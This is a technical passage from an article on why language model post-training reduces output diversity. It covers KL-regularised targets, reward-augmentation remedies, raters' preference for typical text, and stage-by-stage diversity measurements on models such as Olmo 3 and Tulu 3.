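Here $y$ is any answer whose reward is above a threshold, and $z$ is the most likely such answer under the reference model. In the example above, with $\beta = 0.1$, the rarer correct answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.22, which makes the two correct answers equally likely under the target. With this change, called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), many runs on the integer task produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still used the correct format.

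The benefit was less clear for chat. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave to a prompt. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.96 and 3.88 after two standard methods, and 4.14 and 4.62 after two versions of MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. Both versions also scored higher than the standard methods on a reward model not used in training. But MARA did no better than the standard methods when they measured diversity by meaning, using numerical representations of the answers.

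*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse, and needs careful tuning to do so. Its method, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the model's current probability for that outcome, so outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.5 settle at probabilities of two thirds and one third. This is Khalifa and colleagues' weighting with a target proportional to the reward. Such a target can give bad answers too much weight when there are many of them. A thousand poor answers with a reward of 0.01 each would together be ten times as likely as one good answer with a reward of 1.

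Other researchers change the training data or add a reward for variety. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists one method that selects rare, high-quality answers for preference training and another that rewards novelty and surprise.

### Raters who prefer typical text

The people who compare answers may make the target narrower still. Zhang and colleagues suggest that raters favour familiar text, and they model the reward as

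$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of this typicality bias. Substituting it into the target gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Two equally good answers no longer keep their original odds. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and if $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, they become 729 to 1.

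Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the likelier answer more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to compute the likelihood. But answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity, and clearer writing may also be more predictable. The estimates also use the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, so they do not show how much the target sharpens in practice.

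Collecting more ratings would not remove such a bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfect estimate of the raters' preferences would include it.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems written by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss came before any training on preference pairs, so raters' choices between answers cannot explain that part.

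Their remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several answers together with their probabilities. This kept the poems' diversity at around 30% through the later stages of training, so the model could still write varied poems when prompted to. The stated probabilities may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking only for a list of answers usually works about as well or better. In one comparison on simple questions, with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked only for a list and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities.

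### Diversity at each stage of training

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, through their training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

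| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from worked solutions by only two teacher models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, and further fine-tuning on answers from more varied sources restored some of the lost diversity. DPO then removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had little left. Supervised fine-tuning, which only raises the probability of its examples, accounts for the largest loss in both. But it does not always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuned models can also be more diverse than their training data, depending on the model and dataset.

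RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. It kept nearly all of its diversity, even though the reinforcement learning penalised wrong answers and had no KL penalty. But it also learned less, solving 50% to 61% of school arithmetic problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Some diversity is lost because the model makes fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone to separate this from other lost diversity. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests.

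*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) compared training methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The models learned to summarise Reddit posts and were then tested on news articles. Diversity in meaning was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning alone, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO, so PPO's fresh negatives did not preserve variety here. KTO, which also lowers the probability of undesirable answers, scored 0.41. When the fine-tuning stage used only news summaries, every method scored 0.30 or 0.31. When it used a mix of news and Reddit summaries, PPO scored 0.25 and DPO 0.21, while the other methods still scored 0.30 or 0.31. The amount of variety a method removed therefore depended on the fine-tuning data as well as on the loss.

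### Experiments that separate the causes

A sharp target, biased preference data and squeezing can all make a model's outputs narrower, but they respond to different changes.

| Possible cause | Change to make | Keep the same | Result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp target | Rewards, or the strength of the KL penalty | Model and training method | Odds between answers follow the formula for the target |
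| Biased preference data | Labels, so that they no longer favour typical text | Prompts, answers and loss | Equally good answers keep their original odds |
| Squeezing | The upward push that a penalty gives other outputs | Target and data | The model ends up closer to its target |

Biased raters can't explain the collapse in the integer task, because a fixed rule assigned the rewards. MARA changed only the rewards and prevented most of the collapse, which is good evidence that the target matters. But the ordinary runs lost more diversity than equal rewards require, so the training process probably also contributed. We can't tell from this task whether squeezing was responsible, because rewards and penalties give the same average push.

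Changing the starting model does not separate the effects of the target from those of the training process, because the starting model is usually also the reference model, which helps define the target. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) ran DPO from two starting points in four settings. DPO made the models' outputs less like human responses in all four settings when it followed fine-tuning on human responses, but more like them in three of the four without that fine-tuning. Ren and Sutherland's "extend" test of squeezing has the same problem, because fine-tuning on the rejected answers also changed the reference model.

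Luo and colleagues' correction is a better test of squeezing because it changes how training computes each step but not the loss. With the correction, the model's most confident answers stopped gaining probability, so the target alone does not explain why they gained it before. Their measurements do not show how varied the sampled answers were. Researchers could find out how much variety squeezing removes by running the same comparison on a task with a few known correct answers, where they can calculate the target exactly.
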